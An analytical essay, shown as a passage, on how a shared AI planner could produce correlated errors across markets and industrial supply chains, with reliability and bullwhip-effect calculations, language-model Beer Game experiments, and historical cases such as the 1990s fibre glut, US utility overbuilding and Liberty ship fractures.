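The programs may also share a learning bias. If each one stops trading boldly after a few unlucky losses, like the people in Hedden and Raghavan's model who abandon the better option, they all end up trading cautiously. No program needs to respond to any other, so this is closer to a correlated error than to a conspiracy.

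Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and the Wharton paper itself says there is none. The objection to the word is fair and matters for the law, but it does not change the effect on prices. Steelmakers whose planning models learned from past profits could similarly drift towards building too little, without any executive intending it.

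### Feared harm and observed harm

Hansen and Lee summarise financial authorities' concerns about several kinds of correlated trading. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned about market concentration in 2025. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, pointed to model monoculture in 2024, as did the economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann, who also expect crises to become more intense because AI can respond to shocks quickly. The International Monetary Fund's 2024 stability report lists herding among the most frequently cited risks of generative AI in capital markets.

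In *Artificial Intelligence*, a speech on hypothetical future scenarios, Barr (2025), speaking as the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned that generative AI could lead to herding and concentrate risk. Generative AI in trading could both increase and decrease financial stability, according to another Federal Reserve speech in November 2025.

Hansen and Lee write that firms are at an early stage of adopting generative AI and that its effects on whole markets have not yet appeared. There is already some evidence of reliance on one model. They cite a study that used ChatGPT outages to show that investors rely on it enough to affect trading decisions and market outcomes, though such effects are not necessarily harmful.

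The best observed example of harm from similar models is still August 2007, when quantitative funds were using older statistical methods. The losses fell mostly on the funds themselves, and most of the price movement reversed within days. The 2010 flash crash shows how quickly trading programs can amplify a fall in prices, but it is weaker evidence against relying on a few models because the programs were not alike.

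### From share prices to factories

The funds hurt in 2007 were similar because they used the same data and vendors, and industrial firms could easily become similar for the same reason. Firms may also overestimate how much others can absorb. A steel merchant who trades large quantities every week but keeps only a few days' stock resembles the high-frequency traders of 2010, who handled a third of the trading volume but could hold only very small positions.

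Information cascades are probably more likely in industry than in trading. Companies announce new plants but keep their forecasts private, and no dealer raises the cost of entering the market after each announcement. Land and equipment prices may rise, but usually much more slowly than share prices adjust.

A single error in a shared planner could start a cascade. Suppose three steelmakers announce expansions because copies of one model wrongly forecast high demand. A fourth steelmaker's copy might then treat the announcements as three independent pieces of evidence, although all three came from the same forecast it had already made.

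The main difference is speed. A fund can close its positions in minutes, but a steel mill takes years to build. An industrial error therefore builds up slowly, and firms that notice it early can cancel orders or stop construction. (Orders for parts can react much faster than factories, and can grow as they pass from one supplier to the next.)

Once the mills are built, however, a rebound like the one on 10 August 2007 is unlikely. Many kinds of investors buy underpriced shares, but the natural buyers of an unwanted steel mill are other steelmakers, who also have too many mills if they followed the same forecast. A five-second trading pause gave buyers time to return to the E-mini market in 2010, but a pause in construction leaves money tied up in half-finished plants.

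How long a surplus lasts depends on how fast demand grows. If an industry has built 10 percent too much capacity and demand grows by 3 percent a year, the surplus takes a little over three years to disappear. If demand doubles every year, as in some forecasts of an AI-directed buildout, it takes about seven weeks, provided that firms stop adding capacity and customers still want the kind of plants already built. Fast growth also creates shortages quickly. If demand doubles every year, an industry that starts with just enough capacity and stops expanding for seven weeks ends up with demand 10 percent above what it can produce.

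## How one planner's error passes through the stages of a buildout

How far a planning error spreads from one industry to the next, and how long it goes unnoticed, depends on which part of the plan was wrong.

### Three errors in one chain

Suppose a shared planner sets the capacity of every stage in a buildout of new factories. It forecasts demand for 100 factories a year and assumes each needs 500 tonnes of copper. The copper mines therefore expand to produce 50,000 tonnes a year, and the steel mills, transformer plants and construction firms expand based on the same forecast.

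If the planner plans for 100 factories and customers turn out to want 120, the error enters at the end of the chain. It affects every stage, because the planner works backwards from the number of factories to the copper, steel and labour they require. The mines sell all their copper and no stage waits for another, so nothing looks wrong inside the chain. The shortage appears only when the customers arrive, and by then every stage is a sixth too small.

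Now suppose the demand forecast is right, but each factory actually needs 600 tonnes of copper. The mines, the smelters and the makers of mining equipment are all too small because they were all sized using the same wrong figure, and the country has enough copper for only 83 factories. Customers again go short by a sixth, but this time a sixth of the capacity at every other stage also stands idle. Anyone who compares the first finished factory with the plan can see the true figure. Stocks of copper may hide the shortage for some months after that, and new mines take years to open.

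A flaw in a standard design enters before construction starts but is the last error to show. Suppose every factory has the same cooling pump, whose seals fail after eighteen months. Any mill or power station with that pump has the same flaw. Until the first seals fail, output, orders and stocks all look normal, so even a careful comparison of the plan with the accounts would not reveal the problem.

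### Ten stages in series

A shared planner can make a chain either safer or more dangerous, depending on how much redundancy the chain has. Suppose a buildout has ten essential stages with one producer at each, so any producer's failure stops the chain. Each producer has a 5 percent chance of a planning error serious enough to stop its production. If the errors are independent, all ten producers keep working with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, so the chain stops about 40 percent of the time. If all ten rely on one planner and a single error would stop them all, the chain stops only 5 percent of the time, because the failures coincide.

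Redundancy reverses the result. Suppose each stage has four producers, any one of which could supply the whole chain. If their errors are independent, all four producers at a stage fail with probability 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000, and the ten-stage chain stops about 0.006 percent of the time. If all producers at every stage share the same error, the chain stops 5 percent of the time, 800 times as often.

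Even a small shared risk removes most of this protection. If a tenth of each producer's risk comes from a cause common to all forty, as in the beta-factor model, the chain stops about 0.5 percent of the time, 80 times as often as it would with independent errors.

However, if any one of four producers can supply a whole stage, that stage has four times the capacity it needs, and few industries would pay for that. The table shows how the result changes with less spare capacity.

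| Producers needed at each stage | Independent errors | A tenth of the risk shared | One fully shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only one | 40% | 37% | 5% |
| Any 1 of 4 | 0.006% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Any 2 of 4 | 0.5% | 0.9% | 5% |
| Any 3 of 4 | 13% | 11% | 5% |
| All 4 | 87% | 84% | 5% |

A ten-stage chain is still safer under one shared planner when each stage has a third more capacity than it needs (it needs three of its four producers). Independent planners are safer only when each stage has about twice the capacity it needs.

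The 5 percent in the last column also assumes that the planner's error affects every stage at once. A wrong demand forecast does, but the same planner can also be wrong about copper and, for unrelated reasons, about steel. If its errors are independent between stages but shared by all the producers within a stage, the chain stops 40 percent of the time, with or without redundancy. With a real shared planner, the chain would probably stop between 5 and 40 percent of the time.

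How firms are divided among planners can matter more than the number of planners. Suppose each of the ten stages has its own planner, which all four producers at that stage use. The chain then stops 40 percent of the time, because the four producers at a stage always fail together. If instead there are only four planners, each directing one producer at every stage, production stops only when all four planners fail at the same stage. This happens 0.0006 percent of the time if each planner's error affects all its stages at once, and 0.006 percent if its errors at different stages are independent. An industry that buys specialised software for each stage could therefore have more planners but much less protection against stoppages.

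These percentages measure how often a chain stops, not how hard it is to restart. In the chain with one producer per stage, a fully shared error stops all ten stages, while nearly four out of five stoppages from independent errors involve only one. The producers at the other nine stages can then lend engineers to the stopped stage or wait while it recovers.

### When stages are too small

Most planning errors leave a producer too small but still operating. If every factory needs something from every stage, the smallest stage limits the number of factories, and extra capacity elsewhere doesn't increase it.

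Suppose ten stages each build for the demand they forecast. The forecasts are unbiased, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 10 percent. If the stages forecast independently, the smallest stage, which limits the chain's output, is on average 15 percent below demand. If they share one equally accurate forecast, output is on average only 4 percent below demand, because all the stages match and the forecast is too low only half the time.

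With four equal producers at each stage, independent errors partly cancel, but the average shortfall is still 7.7 percent. Each stage would need about fifteen independent producers to do as well as the shared forecast. Coordination between stages therefore matters a great deal for ordinary errors of this kind, and a case for independent planners has to rest on rarer and larger errors.

This calculation overstates the advantage in one respect, because steelmakers and copper mines can see what their customers are ordering and so don't forecast in isolation.

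### How orders grow along the chain

Orders are a distorted record of demand. Procter & Gamble executives noticed that shops sold a fairly steady number of nappies, while orders from distributors varied widely and the company's own orders to suppliers varied even more. This growth in variability at each stage up the supply chain is called the bullwhip effect. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, traced it to four causes. Firms treat a rise in orders as a sign of further growth, they order in batches, they stock up when prices are low, and they order more than they need when they expect a shortage.

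Inflated orders during a shortage are a particular danger in a buildout. Suppose four builders each need 100 transformers, and a factory that can make only 300 divides them in proportion to orders. If everyone orders 100, everyone gets 75. If one builder orders 200 while the others still order 100, it gets 120. All four therefore have reason to inflate their orders, and if they do, the factory can no longer tell how many transformers they need. If copies of one planner forecast the same shortage, the builders may all inflate their orders in the same week. Lee and colleagues suggest dividing scarce goods in proportion to past sales instead, as General Motors did with its dealers.

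Batches become a bigger problem when they coincide. Suppose ten builders each use one transformer a week and order five at a time. If they stagger their orders evenly, the factory receives orders for ten transformers every week. If they all order in the same week, it receives orders for fifty and then none for four weeks. Planning software had this effect long before modern AI. Many assembly plants ran their planning systems on the same monthly cycle, and some of their suppliers received more than 70 percent of a month's orders in the last week. A scheduling model with data on all ten builders could stagger their orders, but ten separate copies, each planning for one builder, might well choose the same week.

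The first cause, treating new orders as news about the future, has an exact formula. Chen, Drezner and colleagues, in *The Bullwhip Effect*, consider a firm that forecasts monthly demand as the average of the last p months. It keeps enough goods in stock and on order to cover L months of forecast demand, where L is the time a delivery takes. Each month it replaces what it has just sold and adds L times any change in its forecast. When a new month enters the average and the oldest one drops out, the forecast changes by the difference between them divided by p. The firm's order is therefore

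(1 + L/p) × newest month − (L/p) × dropped month.

If demand varies independently from month to month, the variance of orders divided by the variance of demand is

(1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p².

If deliveries take two months and the average covers eight months, the ratio is 1.6. It is higher if the firm also adjusts a safety stock to its recent forecasting errors. The model assumes that firms can return unwanted goods at no cost. This assumption makes the algebra possible and has little effect in simulations.

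If firms at each stage see only the orders from the stage they supply, these ratios multiply along the chain. If firms at every stage see the final customers' demand and base their forecasts on it, the lead time L in the formula becomes the sum of the lead times up to that stage, and the variance grows much more slowly. The table gives the variance of orders as a multiple of the variance of final demand, again for two-month deliveries and eight-month averages.

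| Stage, counting from the customer | Each stage sees only its customer's orders | Every stage sees final demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 11 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 128 | 18.5 |

Sharing the data removes most of the amplification at the far end of a long chain. But even when all stages use the same data, forecasting method and ordering rule, the tenth stage's orders vary over four times as much as final demand, measured by standard deviation. The remaining amplification comes from revising the forecast. Chen and colleagues point out that orders would vary no more than demand if the stages never changed their target stocks.

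Averaging over a longer period also helps. A 24-month average reduces the 18.5 in the table to about 4. But in an industry that doubles every year, two-year-old figures are of little use for predicting next month, so a planner has to rely on recent data and estimate the growth rate. Chen and colleagues show that estimating a trend makes orders still more variable, even when demand has no trend.

A shared planner could go further than data sharing. Lee and colleagues recommend that one member of the supply chain forecast and order for everyone else, because firms with the same data may still use different methods. Procter & Gamble already had such an arrangement with Walmart. The standard remedy for the bullwhip effect is a limited form of shared planner, and it removes the independence that protects against a wrong forecast.

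### Language models in the Beer Game

Researchers have begun to test how AI agents handle this problem in the Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory form a chain. Each week, every player decides how much to order from the next one up. Deliveries take weeks, only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players pay for both unsold stock and unfilled orders.

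*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) compares language models playing all four roles with more than 100 Georgia Tech students. Older models had roughly twice the students' costs. GPT-5 mini's costs were 33 percent lower than the students', and those of Qwen-3 4B, a small open-weight model, were 77 percent lower. With better information and spending limits, the best setup cut costs by 80 percent.

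Some runs were much worse than these averages. Across 30 runs with identical customer demand, GPT-5 mini's worst cost was more than twice its average. Small differences in the retailer's orders grew at the wholesaler and grew again at the distributor and factory, and they also grew from week to week. Long and colleagues call this the agent bullwhip. It appeared even when customers bought exactly four units every week, so the agents must have created it.

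The runs still varied widely when a majority vote among 10 or even 100 of the model's answers decided each order. Long and colleagues conclude that the problem was how the model played, such as overreacting to unfilled orders and failing to count goods already on their way. Copies of one model held all four positions, so each stage repeated these mistakes and passed a larger swing in orders up the chain. An error in how to respond to orders therefore compounds from stage to stage, unlike the shared error in the ten-stage calculation above, which counted once however many stages had it.

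Several remedies worked better:

- **Showing every agent the customers' current demand** lowered costs by 7 to 38 percent, depending on the model. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of volatility helped a weak model further but made stronger ones do worse than with current demand alone.
- **Capping each agent's spending** lowered Qwen's average cost by 22 percent and its worst by 45 percent. The cap was twice the total customer demand, so in a real industry it would depend on a demand forecast and could be wrong in the same way as the rest of the plan.
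- **Training one model on all four positions** lowered Qwen's average cost by 40 percent and its worst by 52 percent. Independent copies then ran each stage, seeing only local information.

When Long and colleagues instead trained a separate model for each position on that position's costs alone, the chain did worse than with no training. They attribute the shared model's advantage to learning from costs across the whole system. But the best version of the shared model was also rewarded position by position, based on each one's costs from that week onwards, so much of the gain probably came from pooling all four positions' experience in one model. This is good evidence that a shared planner can coordinate stages better than separate ones. However, the shared model had practised on thousands of weeks of simulated demand in a game whose rules never change, and a real buildout would offer no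 such practice.

Mixing models of different quality can also backfire. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, ran the game with DeepSeek and GPT models. Customer demand varied at random between 0 and 8 units a week, and although its distribution never changed, the variance of orders rose by 74 to 82 percent along the chain. Replacing a single wholesaler, distributor or factory with a stronger reasoning model lowered that stage's costs but raised the costs of the whole chain. Upgrading the retailer, which sees real demand, helped somewhat, and upgrading all four stages helped most.

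Jiang and colleagues explain that the stronger model reacted more sharply to orders that were already distorted. Letting every agent see the others' stocks and unfilled orders reduced the swings in every arrangement tested, though orders still grew more variable along the chain. Experiments with people had given the same result. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which repeats one of them with language models, notes that the original players' swings shrank but did not disappear when the players could see each other's stocks.

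The results bear on an old disagreement about what causes the bullwhip effect. The management scholar John Sterman, who studied the Beer Game in the 1980s, attributed it to players misjudging delayed effects. Lee and colleagues replied that sensible firms would amplify orders too, because an unexpected order gives them new information when nobody knows the pattern of demand. Jiang and colleagues removed that reason by keeping the pattern stable, and the language models still amplified orders. The models consistently gave too little weight to goods they had already ordered. In the same game, a simple fixed rule that tracked recent sales and subtracted incoming deliveries produced no significant bullwhip effect. A more sophisticated planner therefore isn't always the safer choice for routine ordering.

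### How much gets built before anyone notices

Bad ordering shows up within weeks, but a flawed design can spread for much longer. If capacity doubles every T years, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/T) during a lag of L years between the first flawed plant and the discovery of the flaw. (Here L is a delay in noticing, not a delivery time.) The older, sound plants then make up 2^(−L/T) of the total, so the share that carries the flaw is

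1 − 2^(−L/T).

| Capacity doubles every | Flaw found after 3 months | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.9% | 3.4% | 10% |
| 2 years | 8% | 29% | 65% |
| 1 year | 16% | 50% | 88% |
| 6 months | 29% | 75% | 98% |

The formula ignores plant retirements and assumes that every new plant has the flaw. If the faulty design is only one of four equally common designs for new plants, the flawed share of capacity falls to a quarter of the figure in the table. With a one-year lag and six-month doubling, that share would be 19 percent instead of 75 percent.

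Plants under construction add to the problem. If capacity doubles every year and a plant takes six months to build, the unfinished plants at any time amount to 41 percent of running capacity. After a one-year lag, half of the running plants and all of the unfinished ones would have the flaw.

To keep the flawed share below 10 percent, an industry that doubles every year has to find the flaw within 55 days, and one that doubles every six months has to find it within 28 days. Inspectors might find a wrong copper figure in that time. To find the pump seals that fail after eighteen months, they would have to test the pumps before the first factory opens, running them much harder than normal. If they wait for the first failure, 65 percent of capacity will have the bad seals if the industry doubles every year, and 88 percent if it doubles every six months.

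Wear at least gives some warning. When the first seals fail in the industry that doubles every year, half of its capacity is less than a year old, and the pumps in that half should last at least another six months. Operators can replace the seals in those pumps in time if manufacturers can make enough new ones. A design flaw triggered by an outside event, such as one that makes a control system fail in an unusual heatwave, would give no such warning, because old and new plants would stop on the same day.

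Fast growth also makes recovery faster. If every flawed plant has to close, the industry shrinks to its size when the flaw first entered. If it can then expand at its old rate, it regains its former size in the same time that the flaw went undetected, whatever its doubling time. A flaw found after a year therefore sets the industry back about a year, whether it grows slowly or quickly. But if the industry doubles every six months, its customers are left with a quarter of the capacity they had come to rely on, while a slow industry's customers lose only a few percent. An industry that uses its own products to build its next factories may not regain its old rate of growth if those products are faulty too.

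### When one sector moves the whole economy

An economy has far more than ten stages, and their errors can largely cancel if they are independent. If 100 sectors of equal size each have output that varies independently with a standard deviation of 10 percent, total output has a standard deviation of only 1 percent. Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues (2012) showed in *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* that troubles in single sectors add up to large swings in the whole economy only if the sectors play very unequal roles as suppliers. If nearly everyone depends on one supplier, such as the electricity industry, nothing offsets its bad years. Whether each sector buys from few others or from many matters little.

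This theorem applies to independent shocks. A shared planner can produce large swings in output even in a perfectly balanced economy, because its errors reach many sectors at once. If the ups and downs of the 100 equal sectors have a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of total output rises from 1 to 3.3 percent.

Economists often start from a result by Charles Hulten to judge how much one sector matters. In an efficient economy, a small fall in one sector's productivity lowers total output by that fall times the sector's sales as a share of GDP. Electricity and the retailer Walmart each have sales of about 4 percent of US GDP, so by this rule a 10 percent loss of productivity in either would lower output by 0.4 percent. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, begin from the objection that losing electricity would be much worse than losing Walmart.

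Hulten's rule holds only for small shocks. For larger ones, the outcome depends on whether buyers can switch to substitutes and whether workers can move to the damaged sector. Shoppers can leave Walmart for other shops, but nearly every producer needs electricity. In the extreme case, where every product needs electricity in a fixed proportion and no workers can move, a 10 percent fall in electricity output lowers total output by 10 percent. A 10 percent rise adds nothing, because other inputs then limit production. If workers can move freely, most of the damage disappears, but people and equipment rarely move freely in the short run.

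The oil crises of the 1970s show the size of the effect. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that world oil production fell 13 percent below its trend between 1973 and 1980. Crude oil sales were 1.8 percent of world GDP in 1972, so Hulten's rule gives a GDP loss of 0.23 percent. But scarcity raised the price of oil, and its share grew to 7.6 percent by 1979. Using the average of the two shares, Baqaee and Farhi put the loss at 0.61 percent, almost three times as much. A planning error may therefore do the most damage in a sector that had a small share of last year's sales. Copper, for example, could be cheap and plentiful until a planning error causes a shortage that holds up the rest of the buildout.

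A shared error that hits all sectors equally creates no bottleneck, because no sector falls behind the others, just as the stages that shared one demand forecast stayed in proportion. But losses can still build up, because industries use each other's products as inputs. Suppose that half the value of every industry's output comes from materials and parts made by other industries, and a flawed standard design makes every plant 1 percent less productive. Final output falls by 1 percent directly, by another half percent because the inputs are scarcer, by a quarter percent because the inputs to those inputs are scarcer, and so on, for a total of 2 percent.

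In their simulations of the US economy, Baqaee and Farhi found that shocks to individual sectors lower average output, because bad shocks reduce output more than equally large good ones raise it. In their main version, the loss is about 1.3 percent of output over four-year periods. They drew each sector's shocks independently, which was reasonable because the productivity growth of different US sectors had an average correlation below 0.05. If many sectors shared a planner, researchers would need to check that assumption again.

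They also note that firms within a sector are mostly substitutes for each other, while sectors mostly are not. One steelmaker's bad planning therefore costs the economy less than the firm's size suggests, while bad planning by the whole steel sector costs more than the sector's size suggests. When all the steelmakers share a planner, its mistakes affect the whole sector instead of one firm.

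## Industries that built to one forecast or one design

Several industries have built to one forecast or one standard design, though none has yet built to the plan of a single AI. American telecom companies in the 1990s and electric utilities in the 1970s built for demand that never came. American shipyards in the Second World War and the French nuclear industry each repeated one flaw across many copies of a design. Other causes added to the loss in each case, which makes the effect of the shared error harder to measure.

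### Doubling every hundred days

In the late 1990s, a belief that internet traffic doubled every 100 days led more than a dozen American companies to build expensive fibre-optic networks. At that rate, traffic would grow about 12.6-fold in a year and about 2,000-fold in three. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T's research laboratories, and his colleague Kerry Coffman found that traffic was doubling only about once a year, or 8-fold in three years. The table compares traffic estimates from Odlyzko's *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* with the growth that the popular claim implied.

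| December | Estimated US backbone traffic (terabytes a month) | If traffic had doubled every 100 days from 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 2,500–4,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 31,000–50,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 390,000–630,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 5–8 million |

The claim had once been roughly true. Traffic grew about tenfold a year in 1995 and 1996, when web browsers and flat-rate access brought in the general public. In 1997 the software company Inktomi published a paper quoting Michael O'Dell, chief scientist of the network company UUNet, as saying that traffic doubled every 100 days. The US Commerce Department repeated the figure in April 1998, citing Inktomi. By then it was out of date. *The size and growth rate of the internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1998) points out that Inktomi's data ended in 1996.

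Analysts, journalists and executives repeated the figure. In late 2000 James Crowe, head of the fibre company Level 3, cited it to financial analysts as proof that fibre supply could not meet demand. Dreazen found in *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, a 2002 Wall Street Journal article, that the Commerce Department and the Federal Communications Commission had both published the figure in reports with WorldCom, UUNet's parent company, as the only source. An investor who read it in both reports and a newspaper had therefore still seen only one forecast. According to people familiar with UUNet, the company routinely counted its network's capacity as traffic. WorldCom denied misleading anyone and said that the figure had always referred to capacity.

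Simple arithmetic would have exposed the error. Odlyzko calculated in *Internet growth* that if traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, it would have grown almost 17 million-fold. Half a billion users would each have been receiving about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night, when most had modems that could handle at most 28,000.

Many engineers knew the claim was false. In *off-topic*, a 2010 message to a mailing list of network operators, Odlyzko summarised what they remembered. Those at large providers could tell from the traffic they exchanged with UUNet, and from equipment suppliers, that UUNet's traffic could not be growing so fast. Some kept quiet out of loyalty to a small profession. Others found the claim useful because expansion budgets get little scrutiny when demand is growing rapidly. AT&T's own internet division was telling customers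 that internet traffic grew tenfold a year, while AT&T's researchers measured a doubling. When Odlyzko corrected the division's staff, many seemed disappointed, although the lower figure meant that AT&T, whose own traffic was growing fourfold, was gaining market share. The industry therefore had independent estimates, but the people who decided what to build either did not see them or had reasons to prefer the higher number.

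From the end of 1997 to the end of 2001, the length of long-distance fibre in the United States grew fivefold, and equipment that sends many colors of light down one strand raised the potential capacity of each fibre a hundredfold. Total potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold, because the internet used only a tenth of long-distance bandwidth in 1997. Telephone calls used 45 percent and grew 10 percent a year, and private company lines and similar services used the other 45 percent and grew 40 percent a year. At those rates, total demand grows fourfold in four years even if internet traffic doubles every year. Many planners had made a second mistake by applying the internet's supposed growth rate to the whole network.

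The research firm Telegeography, cited by Dreazen, estimated that only 2.7 percent of the installed fibre was in use by 2002. Bandwidth prices had fallen by an average of 65 percent in each of the previous two years, and most of the long-distance data carriers had filed for bankruptcy.

The 2.7 percent figure overstates the waste. Carriers lay spare strands on purpose, and even a healthy data network runs well below its limit. Odlyzko (2003), in *Data Networks are Lightly Utilized, and will Stay that Way*, put normal use of internet backbones at 10 to 15 percent of capacity. Use is this low because traffic is uneven and capacity is added in large steps. Most of the 500-fold increase in capacity came from better equipment. If each fibre had carried no more in 2001 than in 1997, capacity would have grown fivefold, only slightly more than the fourfold rise in demand.

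Hogendorn (2004), in *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001*, goes further and disputes that companies overbuilt. He counted 19 national networks in 2001, but many consisted largely of routes swapped with or leased from other carriers. Measured by routes owned, the industry was only as crowded as one with eight equal firms. He concludes that entry was excessive in swaps and leases but not in physical construction. However, his data measure the length of routes, not the number of strands along them, so companies could still have laid far too much fibre along a reasonable number of routes.

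The false growth rate was one of several causes, though it made the others easier to ignore. Easy credit also fed the boom. In *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) stress changes in technology and regulation that made the market very hard to forecast. WorldCom's collapse also involved more than $7.4 billion of accounting irregularities.

A company's own accurate forecast can give it little protection when its competitors forecast badly. Global Crossing, which laid undersea cables, correctly planned for traffic to double every year. It still went bankrupt, partly because competitors who expected much faster growth also laid cables and drove prices down. Accounting problems and an expansion on land also hurt it. Customers gained from the low prices, but nobody could undo the overbuilding, because fibre in the ground has no other use. Carriers that shed their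 debts in bankruptcy could keep operating and undercut those that had not gone bankrupt.

### Seven percent a year

American utilities made a similar mistake a generation earlier, though they had not all relied on a single misleading source. Electricity use grew by 7.1 percent a year from 1960 to 1972, doubling about every ten years, and most utilities forecast demand by assuming that growth would continue. According to *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter in a 1984 report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, these forecasts left out economic growth and the price of electricity. From 1973 to 1982, growth in electricity use averaged only 2.6 percent a year. A utility that planned ten years ahead for 7.1 percent growth and got 2.6 percent would have ended up with 54 percent more capacity than it needed.

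Each utility made its own forecasts, and the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body, added them up. If the forecasts' errors had been independent, the total would have been quite accurate. But nearly all the utilities had used the same method on the same two decades of history, and the same shock hit them all. Electricity prices, after falling for twenty years in real terms, rose about 4 percent a year from 1970 to 1982.

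The slowdown showed up in sales figures almost at once, but utilities at first took it for an anomaly. In 1977 their combined ten-year forecast was for growth of 5.7 percent a year. They lowered it to 4.0 percent by 1980, 2.8 percent by 1983 and 2.2 percent by 1985, according to *Analysis Examines Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand*, from the US government's National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL). The successive forecasts form a fan shape when drawn on one chart. Nelson, Peck and Uhler (1989), in *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future*, compared them with the forecasts of simple statistical models to see whether the utilities should have done better.

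A forecaster who makes full use of each year's news should revise upwards about as often as downwards. If both were equally likely, ten downward revisions in a row, such as those from 1977 to 1987, would happen about one time in a thousand. The utilities were evidently all learning too slowly at the same time. National Economic Research Associates' *NERC summary load forecasts* suggests that they did not foresee the economic slowdown, and that they underestimated either how long high prices would last or how strongly customers would respond to them.

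Meanwhile, the utilities had ordered power stations, and between 1972 and 1983 they cancelled over 100 nuclear units, more than twice the number of coal units they cancelled. They had spent almost $10 billion, in 1982 dollars, on the 26 cancelled sites that had each cost at least $50 million. They had cancelled about 110 of the 246 gigawatts of nuclear capacity ever ordered (a gigawatt is roughly the output of one large reactor).

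Although long construction times gave the utilities a chance to stop building, generating capacity grew by almost 50 percent from 1973 to 1982, while demand grew by about 26 percent. The average reserve margin, the excess of capacity over peak demand, rose from 21 percent to a high of about 37 percent as plants begun under the old forecasts came into service.

The forecasts caused only part of the loss. The real cost of building a nuclear plant rose more than fivefold between plants finished in 1971 and those due in the 1980s, while the cost of coal plants roughly tripled. High inflation also weakened the utilities' finances, so some cancelled reactors would have been bad investments even with strong demand. The Washington Public Power Supply System faced both rising costs and uncertain demand. Time's *Four years after the big scare, nuclear power remains troubled* reported that the planned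 cost of its five reactors rose from $4.1 billion to $23.8 billion in ten years, and that the region might not need the power. According to the journal article *Nuclear plant cancellations*, most of the cost of cancelled plants nationwide fell on electricity customers and taxpayers, who had little say in the decision to build them.

The utilities later erred in the opposite direction. By the late 1980s they were forecasting growth of about 2 percent, and demand repeatedly came in slightly above forecast. *Analysis of Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand* (Hudson, 1993) notes that low forecasts now helped the utilities by reducing pressure from regulators to commit to large plants that might prove unnecessary. Outside advisers did not always check the forecasts independently. *NERC's Cloudy Crystal Ball* (Public Utilities Fortnightly, 2004) describes consultants who deferred to NERC's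 figures because they thought the utilities had better information.

### Ships that broke in two

During the Second World War, American shipyards had to replace merchant ships faster than German submarines could sink them. They used standard designs and welded steel plates together instead of riveting them. A Liberty ship, the best-known type, took about 50 days to build, less than a fifth of the time traditional methods took, according to the University of Kiel's *The Liberty Ships*. In January 1943 the Schenectady, a new tanker of another standard type, the T2, split at its dock. The air was a few degrees below freezing and the load on the deck was modest.

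According to TWI, a British welding research institute, an official inquiry examined 4,694 welded merchant ships and found fractures in 970 of them, or 21 percent. Liberty ships were the largest group examined. In 25 of the 4,694 ships, or about one in 190, the deck or the bottom broke completely. *Liberty ships and welded merchant vessel failures (WWII)* quotes figures of eight ships lost and 26 deaths. Some accounts give higher numbers of fractured ships, including 1,250 in the Kiel account.

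The inquiry traced the fractures to a combination of steel that became brittle in the cold and stress that concentrated at faulty welds and at notches in the structure, such as the square corners of cargo hatches. In the T2 tankers, half of the fractures began in welds that were not near any such notch. The same grade of steel had served well enough in riveted ships, where a crack usually stopped at the edge of a plate. Shipbuilders did not know that they relied on those edges to stop cracks. Welding joined the plates into one continuous piece, so a crack could run right round the ship.

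After the Schenectady broke, the authorities required crack arrestors, riveted seams that interrupt the welded hull and stop a running crack. Yards also reshaped the hatch corners, and steelmakers improved the steel as they learned more. Yards could fit arrestors to ships already at sea, but arrestors only limited the damage from cracks and did not prevent cracking. Sinclair (2008), in *US built merchant ship structural failures*, quotes counts of 785 incidents on 558 ships by September 1944 and 1,442 on 972 ships by April 1946, though the first count was known to be too low. Two T2 tankers, the Pendleton and the Fort Mercer, had all four required arrestors but broke apart in a storm in 1952, and 13 men died, according to The Mariners' Museum.

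The programme was still a clear success by the standards of the war. Replacing all 25 ships that broke completely, at 50 days each, would have used up the time saved on about six Liberty ships. This estimate leaves out the deaths and the repairs to hundreds of other ships, but the gain from fast standard construction was so large that the conclusion would probably hold if both were counted.

The ships also did not all fail at once. They had much the same weakness, but a serious fracture usually required cold, a heavy load and a bad weld or sharp corner in the same place. These conditions seldom occurred on many ships at once, so the fractures were spread over years and the rest of the fleet kept sailing.

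### A crack in one French reactor

French planners in the 1960s, like the American utilities, expected electricity use to double every ten years. According to the research group Global Chance, they forecast that France would use 410 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 1985, about a third more than the 303 TWh it actually used. France planned its nuclear programme around such forecasts and, unlike the United States, built its reactors in large standard series. By 2021 the state-controlled utility EDF ran 56 reactors in four series, which supplied about 70 percent of the country's electricity.

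In late 2021, during a ten-year inspection of the Civaux 1 reactor, EDF found stress corrosion, a slow cracking of metal under load, in pipes connected to the main cooling circuit. The cracks were inside the pipes, next to welds. Civaux 1 had first supplied power in 1997, so the plants of its series had been finished for many years when EDF found the flaw. When a flaw is found that late, the share of flawed plants no longer depends on how fast the industry was growing, because every plant in the series has already been built.

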